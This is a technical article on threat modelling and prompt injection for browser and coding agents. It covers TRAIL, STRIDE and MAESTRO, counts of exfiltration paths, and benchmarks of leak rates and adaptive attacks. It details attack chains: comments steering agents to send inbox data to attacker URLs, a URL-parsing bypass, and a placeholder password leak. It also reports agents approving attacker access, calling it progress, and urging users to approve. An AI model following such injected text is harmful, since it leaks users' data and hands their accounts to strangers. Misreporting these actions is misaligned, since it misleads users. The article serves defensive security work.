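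David C relays a stricter principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that had read a stranger's comment could no longer open the user's inbox or order from her shop account. The principle is less clear about mail already in the chat context, because a stranger is allowed to load web pages and the agent could put the mail in a URL. It would also stop the agent from copying an address from the inbox into the shop's form, since an agent that has read the inbox has read text from everyone who wrote to the user.

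## How to draw the map for a real agent

A developer can use the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two to recognize that a browser agent is dangerous, but needs a map of the particular product to see which of its tools to change. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined seven agentic browsers and found wide differences in how their agents can reach web content, so a developer can't simply reuse the map of a competitor's browser.

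Trail of Bits draws its maps with a method called TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle), which it has also used on ordinary software such as Linkerd, which handles traffic between programs on a cluster of servers. TRAIL began by extending Mozilla's Rapid Risk Assessment from single components to whole systems. It also borrows from NIST SP 800-154, a guide to data-centred threat modelling that describes an attack by where it starts and by the data the attacker uses to reach a weakness elsewhere. Trail of Bits classifies missing controls by the categories in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls.

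### TRAIL step by step

1. List the components. The running example has the agent's loop, the conversation history, the model, the browser profile, the mail site, the shop, the article with its comments, and any server that a commenter controls.
2. Place a trust boundary wherever a security control gates a connection, or should. The mail site demands a cookie before it returns the inbox, so it has a boundary around it. No control decides whether a comment may influence the next tool call, but one should, so the map also needs a boundary between the article and the chat context.
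3. Group the components that share boundaries into zones.
4. Pair the connections between zones with the actors who might exploit them. Trail of Bits calls each pair a threat actor path.
5. Write threat scenarios. Each describes how an actor could exploit a single connection across a boundary.
6. Turn the scenarios into findings. The engineer puts related scenarios together, investigates whether the attack is possible, rates its severity and difficulty, and recommends fixes.
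7. Update the model when the system changes.

A lightweight review stops after step 5 and uses the scenarios to decide which code to inspect.

Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) gives a test for step 3. A component belongs in a zone if an actor who gains access to something else in that zone implicitly gains access to the component too. By this test, the mail site and the shop are barely separate zones. Someone who controls the mailbox can often reset the shop's password, but only after the shop sends a reset link. The map should show that connection.

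Step 4 needs a list of actors. The running example has at least five: the user, a commenter, a website operator, the model provider and the agent. The agent belongs on the list even when no attacker is present. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) recommends modelling every agent both as a rogue actor and as one hijacked by an attacker.

The chat context exchanges data in both directions with five other zones: the model's servers, the mail site, the shop, the browser profile and the external network. That makes ten connections and 10 × 5 = 50 pairs. An engineer can dismiss many of them quickly, such as the user having her own address entered at the shop. Others look impossible but are not. For example, the author of a comment can't access the user's mailbox, but can still cause her mail to move into the chat context if the agent follows instructions in the comment.

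### Counting the combinations of six tools

Some entries in the earlier table of six tools depend on the product. Suppose the click-and-type tool returns only a confirmation, so the agent has to call the page-reading tool to see the result. Suppose also attached files come from strangers and contain nothing private.

| Transfer | Tools that can make it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Read the page, fetch, search the history, search the web, open a file | 5 |
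| CTX_IN | Read the page, fetch, search the history, search the web | 4 |
| CTX_OUT | Fetch, search the web, click and type | 3 |

An attacker who wants private data from the user's accounts or browser needs one tool from each row, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. The same tool can appear more than once in a combination, as in the simplest exploit from Trail of Bits' audit of Comet, where the agent read a page and then fetched two addresses.

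Trail of Bits recommends running tools without the user's cookies and history. If the developer does this only for fetch and web search, the page reader and the history search can still make a CTX_IN transfer, and the count falls to 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. Because the three numbers are multiplied, the count reaches zero only if one of them is zero. Even with no CTX_IN transfers, 5 × 3 = 15 pairs of tools could still leak whatever the user had typed into the chat.

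Halving the number of combinations doesn't halve the risk, because an attacker needs only one that works, and some are far easier to use than others. If fetch no longer carries the user's cookies, an attacker can use hostile text to direct the agent to click through to the mail site and read the page there, which takes one more tool call. A search engine may also infer the user's city from her network address without cookies, so web search may not lose its CTX_IN mark completely.

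The total also depends on the assumptions. Counting every "yes" in the earlier table, including the conditional ones, gives 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 combinations. If fetch and web search no longer have the session, the total drops to 6 × 4 × 3 = 72.

The count is still useful for deciding where to put controls. Fetch and web search appear in all three rows. Removing fetch would leave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of the 60 combinations, while removing the history search would leave 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. The rows also show how many tools a developer must control to eliminate a class. Eliminating CTX_IN requires controlling four tools at the start, but only two after the change to fetch and web search.

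### From scenarios to a finding

In its work on Linkerd, Trail of Bits wrote threat scenarios as table rows, each with an originating zone, a destination zone, actors and a description. Describing the theft of the user's mail this way takes three rows.

| Originating zone | Destination zone | Actor | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| External network | Chat context | Author of a comment | The comment contains instructions. The user asks for a summary of the article, and the page-reading tool adds the comment to the prompt. |
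| Mail site | Chat context | Author of the comment, or the agent itself | The agent fetches the inbox with the user's cookies, although her request concerned only the article. |
| Chat context | External network | Author of the comment | The agent opens an address on the author's server that contains text from the user's mail. |

Together they mean that anyone who can comment on an article may be able to obtain a reader's emails when the reader asks for a summary. The severity of this finding is high. The difficulty of the attack depends on how often the model follows instructions in such comments, which an engineer would have to test.

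Trail of Bits gives each finding a stopgap and a longer-term fix, and prefers several overlapping measures because any one may fail. Here the stopgap could be to disconnect fetch from the user's session. A longer-term fix would restrict where text from the mail site may go.

The second row lists the agent as a possible actor because it might open the inbox without being prompted by a hostile comment, perhaps in a misguided search for background. The model provider would then receive mail that the task didn't need. Removing the cookies from fetch would help whichever actor caused the transfer, but a filter for hostile text wouldn't help here.

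### The same map for a coding agent

One example is an agent that fixes bugs in a company's private code repository and reads bug reports, called issues, which anyone can post on a public page. The private repository takes the place of the mail site, and the issue page belongs to the external network. In the table, we assume that only employees have written the files in the repository.

| Tool | INJECTION | CTX_IN | REV_CTX_IN | CTX_OUT |
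|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read a repository file | No | Yes | No | No |
| Edit a repository file | No | No | Yes | No |
| Comment on an issue | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run a command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Theft requires three transfers, and either of two tools can make each one, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If commands can't reach the network, the count falls to 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. In both of these, an issue tells the agent to read private code, with or without a command, and to post it in a public comment. Requiring approval for public comments would therefore protect the code better than limiting commands further.

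This path also needs no attacker. An agent explaining a bug might paste private code or a log containing a password into its reply.

The edit tool has no CTX_OUT mark, but many companies have a build server that automatically runs new code. Instructions in an issue could lead the agent to change a build script, which could then send data out when the server runs it. The build server therefore needs its own place on the map, with a connection from the repository.

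### When the agent changes

Trail of Bits advises teams to check whether each significant change adds a component, a zone, an actor or a connection across a boundary. During development, it recommends tracking connections between zones rather than between individual components, which keeps the list short enough to maintain. Teams should also record which risks they accept and why.

Suppose the browser's developer adds notes that the agent keeps between chats. Under the access test, the notes belong in the chat context zone, because anyone who steers the agent can also have it save a note. The notes outlast the chat, so the map also needs a connection from one chat to the next, with the comment's author as an actor on it.

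Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, automate part of this work with TITO, their program for finding threats in code. TITO can compare a proposed change with the existing code, report only the threats that the change introduces or alters, and block the change if those threats are serious. This should help when the team adds a tool, but checking the team's code won't reveal that another company's tool server has started to behave differently.

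For that case, Schneider suggests storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's description and checking it at every call. This detects a rewritten description but misses a server that changes what the tool does without changing its description, so the tool still needs limits on the credentials and addresses it can access.

### STRIDE, MAESTRO and attack trees

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying having taken an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security firm Bishop Fox.

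The categories fit the mail theft well when applied to the connections between components. A comment that steers the agent is an elevation of privilege, because it lets a stranger use the user's logins. The request to the stranger's server is information disclosure. Reviewing the components separately reveals less, because each appeared to work normally. The mail site received a valid cookie, the fetch tool returned the page that the agent requested, and the article's site published a comment.

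Bishop Fox argues that STRIDE breaks down for agents because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. This is mainly a problem if the diagram shows the agent as a single box. An engineer can instead draw the agent's loop as a process, the conversation history as a store and the tool calls as flows, and list the agent as an actor.

MAESTRO, which Huang introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), divides the technology into seven layers:

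1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance
7. Agent ecosystem

*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) assigns the parts of a browser agent to these layers. In its scheme, the hostile comment enters with the page text in layer 2 and misleads the model in layer 1. The agent's runtime in layer 3 then issues the tool calls, and the browser in layer 4 carries them out.

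The layers include things that are easy to leave off the four-zone map, such as logs. Mudryi and colleagues give the example of a stored screenshot that shows a user's card number to every engineer with access to the monitoring system. But their scheme puts page text and cookies from every site in layer 2, so it doesn't separate the mail site from the shop, which is a serious omission for an agent in a logged-in browser.

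Analysts can also disagree about where a threat belongs. Huang puts tool misuse under layer 7, while Mudryi and colleagues put it under layer 3. They give opposite reasons for moving beyond STRIDE. Huang objects that it doesn't cover attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data. Mudryi and colleagues object that existing STRIDE-based methods have focused on such attacks and neglected hostile web pages. Neither objection shows that STRIDE's six categories can't describe the mail theft.

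An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and divides it into the steps needed to reach it. Some steps are all necessary, while others are alternatives. For the running example, the tree looks like this:

- Goal: a commenter obtains the user's private data. All of these must happen:
  - Hostile text reaches the agent through any one of five tools.
  - The model follows the text.
  - Private data enters the chat context through any one of four tools.
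  - The agent sends the data out through any one of three tools.

With ∨ for "or", the tree is the expression

(*I*₁ ∨ … ∨ *I*₅) ∧ *F* ∧ (*C*₁ ∨ … ∨ *C*₄) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*₃)

where *I*, *C* and *O* stand for INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT by a particular tool, and *F* means that the model follows the text. Multiplying out the brackets gives the same 60 combinations. To make the attack impossible, a developer has to make *F* false or block every alternative inside one pair of brackets. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text, so the brackets are the better place for a firm control.

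Schneider begins by stating the attacker's goal in the form that product teams use for features, because a vague goal produces a vague tree. Here the goal could be "As a commenter, I want the agent to send me the user's mail, so that I can take over her accounts." He also cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues in which practitioners found attack trees easy to understand. That supports using trees in a workshop, but it doesn't show that people who draw them find more attacks. A tree covers only its own goal, so the tree above doesn't include the silent login. An engineer would find that by working through the connections from the chat context to each website.

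### Whether component reviews miss chains of steps

Schneider argues that reviews of individual components miss attacks that combine several legitimate steps. In his example, a reviewer applies STRIDE to an office assistant and approves each part. The mailbox requires a login, software filters the retrieved documents, only authorised staff can change the model's instructions, and the tools are on a permitted list. He argues that an attack like EchoLeak would still succeed because every step works as designed.

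EchoLeak doesn't fit this argument neatly, because Aim Labs relied on gaps in individual controls. A careful review of Copilot's link filter and list of permitted domains might have found two of those gaps. The theft of mail through an article fits better, because the fetch tool and both websites work as their makers intended.

Schneider accepts that STRIDE can expose the attack if the reviewer applies it to the whole path. The disagreement is about how a reviewer finds that path. TRAIL suggests one way, in which each scenario covers a single connection and the engineer joins the scenarios afterwards.

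Joining the transfers requires tracking who influences the agent, as well as matching the end of one transfer to the start of the next. In the mail theft, the comment moves from the external network to the chat context, and the mail moves from the mail site to the chat context. Neither transfer begins where the other ends. They are connected through control, because the comment gives its author influence over the agent, which then fetches the mail. An engineer who lists only data flows could miss this connection, but the actor column shows it because the same author appears in all three rows.

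A reviewer who approves each row separately can still miss how the rows combine. For example, they might accept that fetch can send data out because the chat contains only a public article. That assumption fails when the agent opens the inbox. Trail of Bits recommends keeping a list of such assumptions and checking whether each new connection violates one.

Leath and Huang offer some evidence that analysis of connections can recover a chain, although they present it as an argument for MAESTRO. They ran TITO on a representative agent with five kinds of tool, including shell commands, web browsing and a database. In about three seconds it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. Four of the threats were medium-severity cases of data crossing a trust boundary without a check. TITO linked them into a path from the user's message through the model and its tools to storage and outside systems.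 It seems to have found this path mostly by tracing data flows, and the layer labels helped to describe the result.

They also report that every tool-using agent they scanned had critical findings. If so, a critical rating can't help a security team decide which agent to fix first. Both articles argue from worked examples, and their authors have an interest in the answer: Schneider sells assessments that use his method, and Leath and Huang promote their own program. A better test would be to give the same agent to several teams, each using a different method, and compare the attacks each team missed.

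### An earlier threat model: Browser Use

Mudryi and colleagues published what they call the first end-to-end threat model for browsing agents in May 2025, eight months before Trail of Bits published its four zones. They studied Browser Use because its code is public and it performed as well as commercial agents. Its reported success rate on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, was 89.1%, compared with 87% for OpenAI's Operator.

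The researchers' model uses MAESTRO's layers, and they rated each threat by its estimated likelihood and impact. For example, they rated prompt injection critical and poisoning the agent's working memory low. These ratings are judgements and aren't based on measured attack rates. The more concrete results were two vulnerabilities found by reading the code.

One flaw was in the check that limits the agent to domains a developer has permitted. Version 0.1.44 took the part of the address that names the server and kept only the text before the first colon. But that part can begin with a user name and password, followed by an @ sign. In `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`, the check found the permitted domain `example.com`, while the browser went to `localhost`, the machine it was running on. Mudryi and colleagues rated the flaw critical, and the developers fixed it in version 0.1.45.

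The other vulnerability could expose passwords. Browser Use can hide them from the model behind placeholders such as `x_password`, which it replaces with the real passwords before it carries out an action. Mudryi and colleagues wrote instructions in a public GitHub issue, disguised them as a system message, and had the agent read the repository's issues. The agent's new task was to visit a site the researchers controlled and submit every placeholder from the prompt. Since Browser Use fills in the real values, the site would receive the passwords.

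In this attack, the passwords go directly from a store on the user's side to the attacker's site without entering the chat context, so the count of 60 combinations wouldn't include the attack. Placeholders can keep a secret from the model's provider and still let an attacker steal it. The map needs to show the password store as a separate component, connected to every site where the agent can type. A sensible control would release each password only to the site it belongs to.

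The published demonstration didn't set a list of permitted domains, so it shows a danger of Browser Use's default, which is to allow every address. A correctly enforced list could have blocked the attacker's site, although before version 0.1.45 an attacker might have bypassed it through a faulty address check. Mudryi and colleagues don't report how many times they tried the attack or how often it succeeded.

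## How often agents move data across boundaries

A map shows which transfers an agent can make, but not how often the model follows hostile text (*F* in the attack tree). SOPBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, measures this for one path, in which the agent handles private data on one site and then writes it into another.

### From private pages to public ones

SOPBench has ten kinds of source page, where the private data starts, and five kinds of sink, where the data may end up, which makes 50 pairs. The sources are a shop, a bank, an airline, email, a calendar, private messages, an HR portal, a document store, a health insurer and a pharmacy. The sinks are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages as imitations of real sites, which kept real people's data out of the tests.

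In each run, the user first gives the agent an ordinary task on the source page that involves private details, such as a saved card or a recent order. The user then gives it an ordinary task on the sink page, such as replying to a comment. The sink page contains an attacker's instructions to write down the private details, which are already in the chat context from the first task.

A run counts as a violation only if the agent's text exactly matches the data the attacker asked for, so the rates leave out partial leaks, such as half of a card number. But the benchmark also makes the attacker's job easier, because each hostile instruction asks for the specific details the agent has just handled. An attacker on Reddit wouldn't normally know that a reader had come from her pharmacy's site.

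The leak rate depends heavily on the pair of sites. With GPT-5.4 and hand-written injections, BrowserOS leaked data from the HR portal to Reddit in 3% of runs, but it leaked data to Google Forms in 100% of runs for nine of the ten sources. Averaged over the ten sources, the rate was about 20% for Reddit and 98% for Google Forms. One likely reason is that people often enter personal details in forms, so the attacker's question looks like part of the task. Another may be that the attacker controls the whole form, but only a post or comment on Reddit. Wang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

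The leak rate also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 leaked data from the shop to Reddit at a rate of 0.93 in SeeAct and 0.90 in VisualWebArena, two older research agents. The rate was 0.42 in BrowserOS, whose standing instructions warn the model about prompt injection.

Wang and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, in which one model rewrites the hostile text after each trial and another explains why the last version failed. This raised BrowserOS's rate for the HR-portal-to-Reddit flow from 0.03 to 0.49. In a smaller test with saved copies of real pages, hand-written injections succeeded at rates between 0.40 and 1.00, so the imitation pages don't seem to explain the results.

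A person had to run the commercial browsers, Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, by hand, so each has only three runs per pair for each model, compared with 100 for the open-source agents. Three runs are too few to estimate the leak rate for a single pair precisely. Three leaks in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and no leaks with a rate as high as 71% (95% intervals). The combined results are more informative. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of its 150 runs.

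### Leaks without an attacker

In another small test, Wang and colleagues removed the attacker and measured how often BrowserOS copied content from a private page in an iframe (email, insurance or airline) into the outer page when the user asked it to write a summary there. The violation rate was 1.00 for every pair of pages and all three models. The rate was zero when the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no hostile text.

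The difference comes from how the request was worded. A summary of the whole page has to include the framed part, but when the agent visited the pages in turn, the second task didn't require the earlier data.

It's debatable whether the first case is a violation. The user could see the framed page and asked for a summary of everything, so the agent arguably just followed a loosely worded request. If she had typed that summary herself, it would have been a permitted manual flow.

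But the user may not have known that the frame belonged to a different site, or that the outer page's scripts can read a text box before she submits anything. A site owner could exploit this by embedding a private page in a frame next to a box labelled "paste a summary here". The attack needs no hostile instructions, so a filter would have none to catch. The better reading is that she authorised a summary but not sharing it with another site, so the agent should have asked her first.

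A rate of 1.00 is weak evidence of how common such leaks are, because every run used a request that the agent could hardly carry out without moving the data, and sites with private pages can refuse to appear in other sites' frames. The scoring is also unclear, because Wang and colleagues define a match by what the injected text asks for but don't explain what counted as a match when there was none.

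### Approving access that the task never named

An agent can do lasting harm without sending any data itself. If it gives an outsider access to the user's account, the outsider can collect the data later without it passing through the chat context.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested this in two situations. The first involves a consent screen, where a user decides whether another company's app may access her account. The user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page claims that the export is blocked until someone clears an access review, and tells the reader to choose the "default positive option". The note links to a consent screen on another origin, whose only button is "Approve access".

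In the second situation, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the guide lists an attacker's webhook to register. A webhook is an address to which a service automatically sends notifications of events in an account.

Hossen ran Browser Use with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with GPT-5.5. Without a defence, the agent approved the access in all 53 runs of the first situation and registered the address in all 20 runs of the second. In 92 runs with a harmless note instead, it never attempted either action.

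The consent result is the more troubling of the two, because "summarise the next steps" cannot be read as permission to give a company access to the account. The note described the approval as something the task required, without telling the agent to ignore its task, and the agent's final answer reported the approval as progress.

The webhook case is closer to the iframe case. The user told the agent to follow the guide, and the guide listed an address. Hossen counts the registration as unauthorised because the user never chose where her billing events should go. That rule is sensible for such a sensitive setting, but it would also forbid the agent from registering a legitimate address listed in a guide.

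Hossen then added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that page text was untrusted. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the access in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, it approved the access in only 1 of 10 runs on another version of the pages, which marked the note as untrusted in the page's code and used the standard vocabulary of consent screens. With so few runs, the size of the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that test pages with obvious labels can make a defence look more effective than it is.

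A check on the server was more reliable. Before the agent starts, the server receives the app and account, or the webhook address, named in the user's task, and it rejects requests for anything else. The agent still tried to complete the forbidden action in all 70 attack runs, and the server refused every time. In 73 runs where the task named the action, the server allowed it.

The check didn't fully stop the attack. In 49 of the 53 consent runs where the server refused, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve the access review herself. She might well do so, since the advice came from her own assistant.

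These perfect scores come from a narrow set of tests. Hossen ran the server himself, without a login step or a second confirmation, and used one note per situation. A vaguer note in small print worked in only 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with the older GPT-5.4. The server check also relied on a simple program that recognised two fixed forms of task. A real product would need to extract the same information from whatever the user typed.

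### Rates that developers report

Developers report much lower figures, many of them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic published browser results for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* adds results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. VentureBeat gives the figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The OpenAI figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

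| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, attacker who adapts | 8.0% of attempts; 1.4% with the newest safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200; 57.1% after 200 with safeguards | VentureBeat |
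| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, not only in browsers | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |

The rows use different tests, so only the two results from the same general test are directly comparable. They show an improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat, but often failed to resist attacks in a graphical interface.

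The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would give 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts weren't independent. Some of its test cases probably resist almost any number of attempts. Even so, attackers succeeded about 13 times as often with 100 attempts as with one.

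The zero for Opus 5 is the most impressive result in the table, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The scenarios also come from the developer's testers, and real attackers may try something the testers didn't think of. Anthropic's claim covers only its own software, so the same model might not get the same result in another company's browser.

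### Attackers who revise their text

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between fixed and revised attacks. The researchers, several of whom work at Perplexity, collected 32,187 injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They rebuilt the surrounding pages to protect people's privacy but left the hostile text unchanged.

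They then tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks. If the original text failed, other models studied the agent's behaviour, rewrote the text and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded for five of the models. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something beyond the agent's answer, such as a file or a message.

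| Model | Original text | After revision | After revision, attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 against the original text (first column) but was by far the most resistant after revision. A developer who chose a model by its rate against known attacks could therefore choose one that is less resistant to revised ones.

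Chen and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox, not in finished browsers with all their safeguards. Their attacker could also see how the agent had failed, which someone who posts a comment on a public page usually can't. But an attacker could get similar feedback by practising on their own copy of the browser, then post only the comment that worked.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules). The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the rate above 90% for most.

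The defences were of four types:

- **Prompting** repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, or marks which text to trust. Two such defences allowed about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks and more than 95% of the adapted ones.
- **Training** exposes the model to known attacks. For one model, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- **Filtering** uses a second model to detect hostile text. Adapted attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.
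- **Secret checks** look for signs of manipulation that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. One runs the agent again with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The attackers defeated it with text that told the model to behave if it was only summarising.

An automated search for attacks succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them. One of the successful texts was disguised as a procedure that the agent had to complete before it could continue with the user's request, much like Hossen's note about the access review.

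Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in the filter tests, access to the detector's confidence score. Their results show that attackers with these advantages can beat the defences, but don't establish that ordinary attackers will. The researchers still recommend detectors as a limited extra layer to stop unsophisticated attacks.

Wang and colleagues tested five browser filters on SOPBench's sink pages, and none kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. BrowseSafe, Perplexity's earlier filter, missed between 41% and 64% of hostile pages, depending on the site, and flagged between 7% and 39% of clean ones. Chen and colleagues trained a successor that wrongly flagged only 1.35% of clean pages when it read their HTML. But they trained and tested it on pages from the same collection, so it may do worse against new kinds of attack.

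A model can also recognise an injection and follow it anyway. In 74% of the cases where a model followed hostile text in Chen and colleagues' tests, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. Better detection by the main model therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

### Better models or enforced boundaries

If models resist injection better with each release, a developer might reasonably ask whether boundaries are worth their drawbacks. Resistance has improved substantially. After 64 attempts, attackers got Claude Sonnet 5 to change something on only 7.90% of the relevant tasks, compared with 91.41% for Kimi K2. If later models improve further, most users may never encounter a successful attack.

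Boundaries also have drawbacks. Hossen's server check would make a user restate her task to include the webhook address, even if the guide she pointed to was harmless. Hossen also cites an argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that an attacker can construct a context in which a forbidden transfer looks legitimate, and that rules strict enough to prevent this will also block legitimate transfers. Boundaries do not protect against false answers, which only the model's own judgement can prevent.

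One argument for boundaries is that an attacker can reach many agents with a single comment. At Anthropic's rate of 1.4% per attempt, a comment that reached 1,000 agents would succeed about 14 times. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection-based defences usually make attacks less likely without ruling out any type of attack, and that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

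Resistance also varies between models. When a task named one account and the consent screen named another, GPT-5.5 refused to approve the access in all 8 of Hossen's runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve it in all 5. A company that switched to a cheaper model could lose that protection without changing its browser's code, whereas a check on the server would stay the same.

The adaptive attacks are only indirect evidence for enforced boundaries. All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke depend on a model's behaviour or a detector's output, so the results show that such defences are weak but don't test whether enforced boundaries hold. Hossen's 70 refusals don't show this either, because a server that compares two values correctly will always refuse a mismatch.

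Boundaries can fail too, as the lists of permitted domains in Browser Use and Copilot did. An engineer can find such a gap, fix it and test the fix, but can't do the same for every wording of a hostile comment.

The iframe case is the clearest reason to keep boundaries, because it involves no hostile text. A model that ignored every injection would still have written the user's email into the outer site's text box. Only a system that tracks where the data came from, as Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard does, can detect that it is about to reach a different site.

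The evidence favours an enforced boundary around even the best current models when they handle private data or can take actions that are hard to undo. An open trial could change that if skilled attackers who knew the model's defences and had unlimited attempts still failed to make it leak data or change an account.

Better models could weaken boundaries that rely on user approval. If a model rarely follows hostile text, nearly every warning will concern an action the user wanted, and the user may learn to approve them all. A check that compares the action with the user's original request doesn't depend on the user's attention.

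## Separate sessions and rules based on origin

A boundary is easiest to enforce when the agent has no means of crossing it. For example, a fetch tool without the user's cookies can't return her inbox, even if a comment under an article tells the agent to fetch it. Trail of Bits recommends removing this kind of access as a short-term measure, and treats rules about where data may go as longer-term work.

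### Tools without the user's session

The first measure is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser or a minimal, sandboxed browser engine. Tools there can't use or set the user's cookies, read or write her history, or open the data that websites have stored in her own browser. This closes CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN for those tools but leaves INJECTION and CTX_OUT open.

Most of the attacks on logged-in sites then fail. The mail site returns a login page instead of the inbox. A magic link logs only the separate browser in to the attacker's account, and the user never types anything there. Polluted history also stays in the separate browser. An attacker can still make the agent give false answers or leak the chat, including anything the user has typed or attached.

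Separate sessions greatly limit what the agent can do. It can summarise a public article or look up a price, but it can't find an email, check an order or fill the basket in the user's account. Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to log in again inside the tools' browser when a task needs an account. That reopens both transfers for one site instead of for every site where she is logged in. Separation protects her less if the browser keeps the login after the task. Ukani and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent kept cookies between tasks, so a browser that starts out empty may hold several sessions after a few weeks.

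Products in 2026 differ in whose session the agent uses. OpenAI's Codex extension and Google's agent in Chrome work in the user's own browser. ChatGPT's agent mode controls a remote browser, which has none of the user's cookies until the user signs in there. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way to set permissions for that remote browser. The agent opened Gmail in it without asking, although OpenAI's chat mode asked for approval each time an action needed permission. A separate session therefore limits which accounts the agent can reach, but not what it does in an account once someone has logged it in.

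### One tool per service

A designer can also replace general tools with narrow ones, such as a dedicated Gmail tool. In the running example, one tool could look up a contact's address in the user's mail and another could enter an address in a shop order. Neither can open an arbitrary web page, so hostile text can't make the agent use them to send the user's mail to an attacker's server. Limited harm is still possible, because an email that claims to come from the friend could give a false address, and the agent might have the parcel sent there.

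The protection depends on removing the general-purpose tools. If a developer adds a Gmail tool but keeps a fetch tool that sends the user's cookies, the agent only gains another path to the user's email.

| Measure | INJECTION | CTX_IN | REV_CTX_IN | CTX_OUT | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in a separate browser | Open | Closed until she logs in there | Closed until she logs in there | Open | Any task in her accounts, unless she logs in again |
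| One tool per service, no general tools | Open if a tool returns outsiders' text | Only from the chosen services | Only the actions that the tools offer | Only through tools that send something | Any site without a tool |

### A same-origin rule for the chat

For agents that keep general tools and the user's session, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy. Let *S* be the set of origins whose content is in the chat context. Each page that a tool loads adds its origin to *S*, and so does each attachment, with every file counting as a separate origin. The rule has two parts:

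- The agent may send a request to origin *o* if and only if *S* = ∅ or *S* = {*o*}.
- The agent may search the web if and only if *S* = ∅.

When *S* contains two origins, the software can't determine which of them influenced the model's output. A request to one site might contain the other's data or result from the other's instructions, so the rule blocks all requests.

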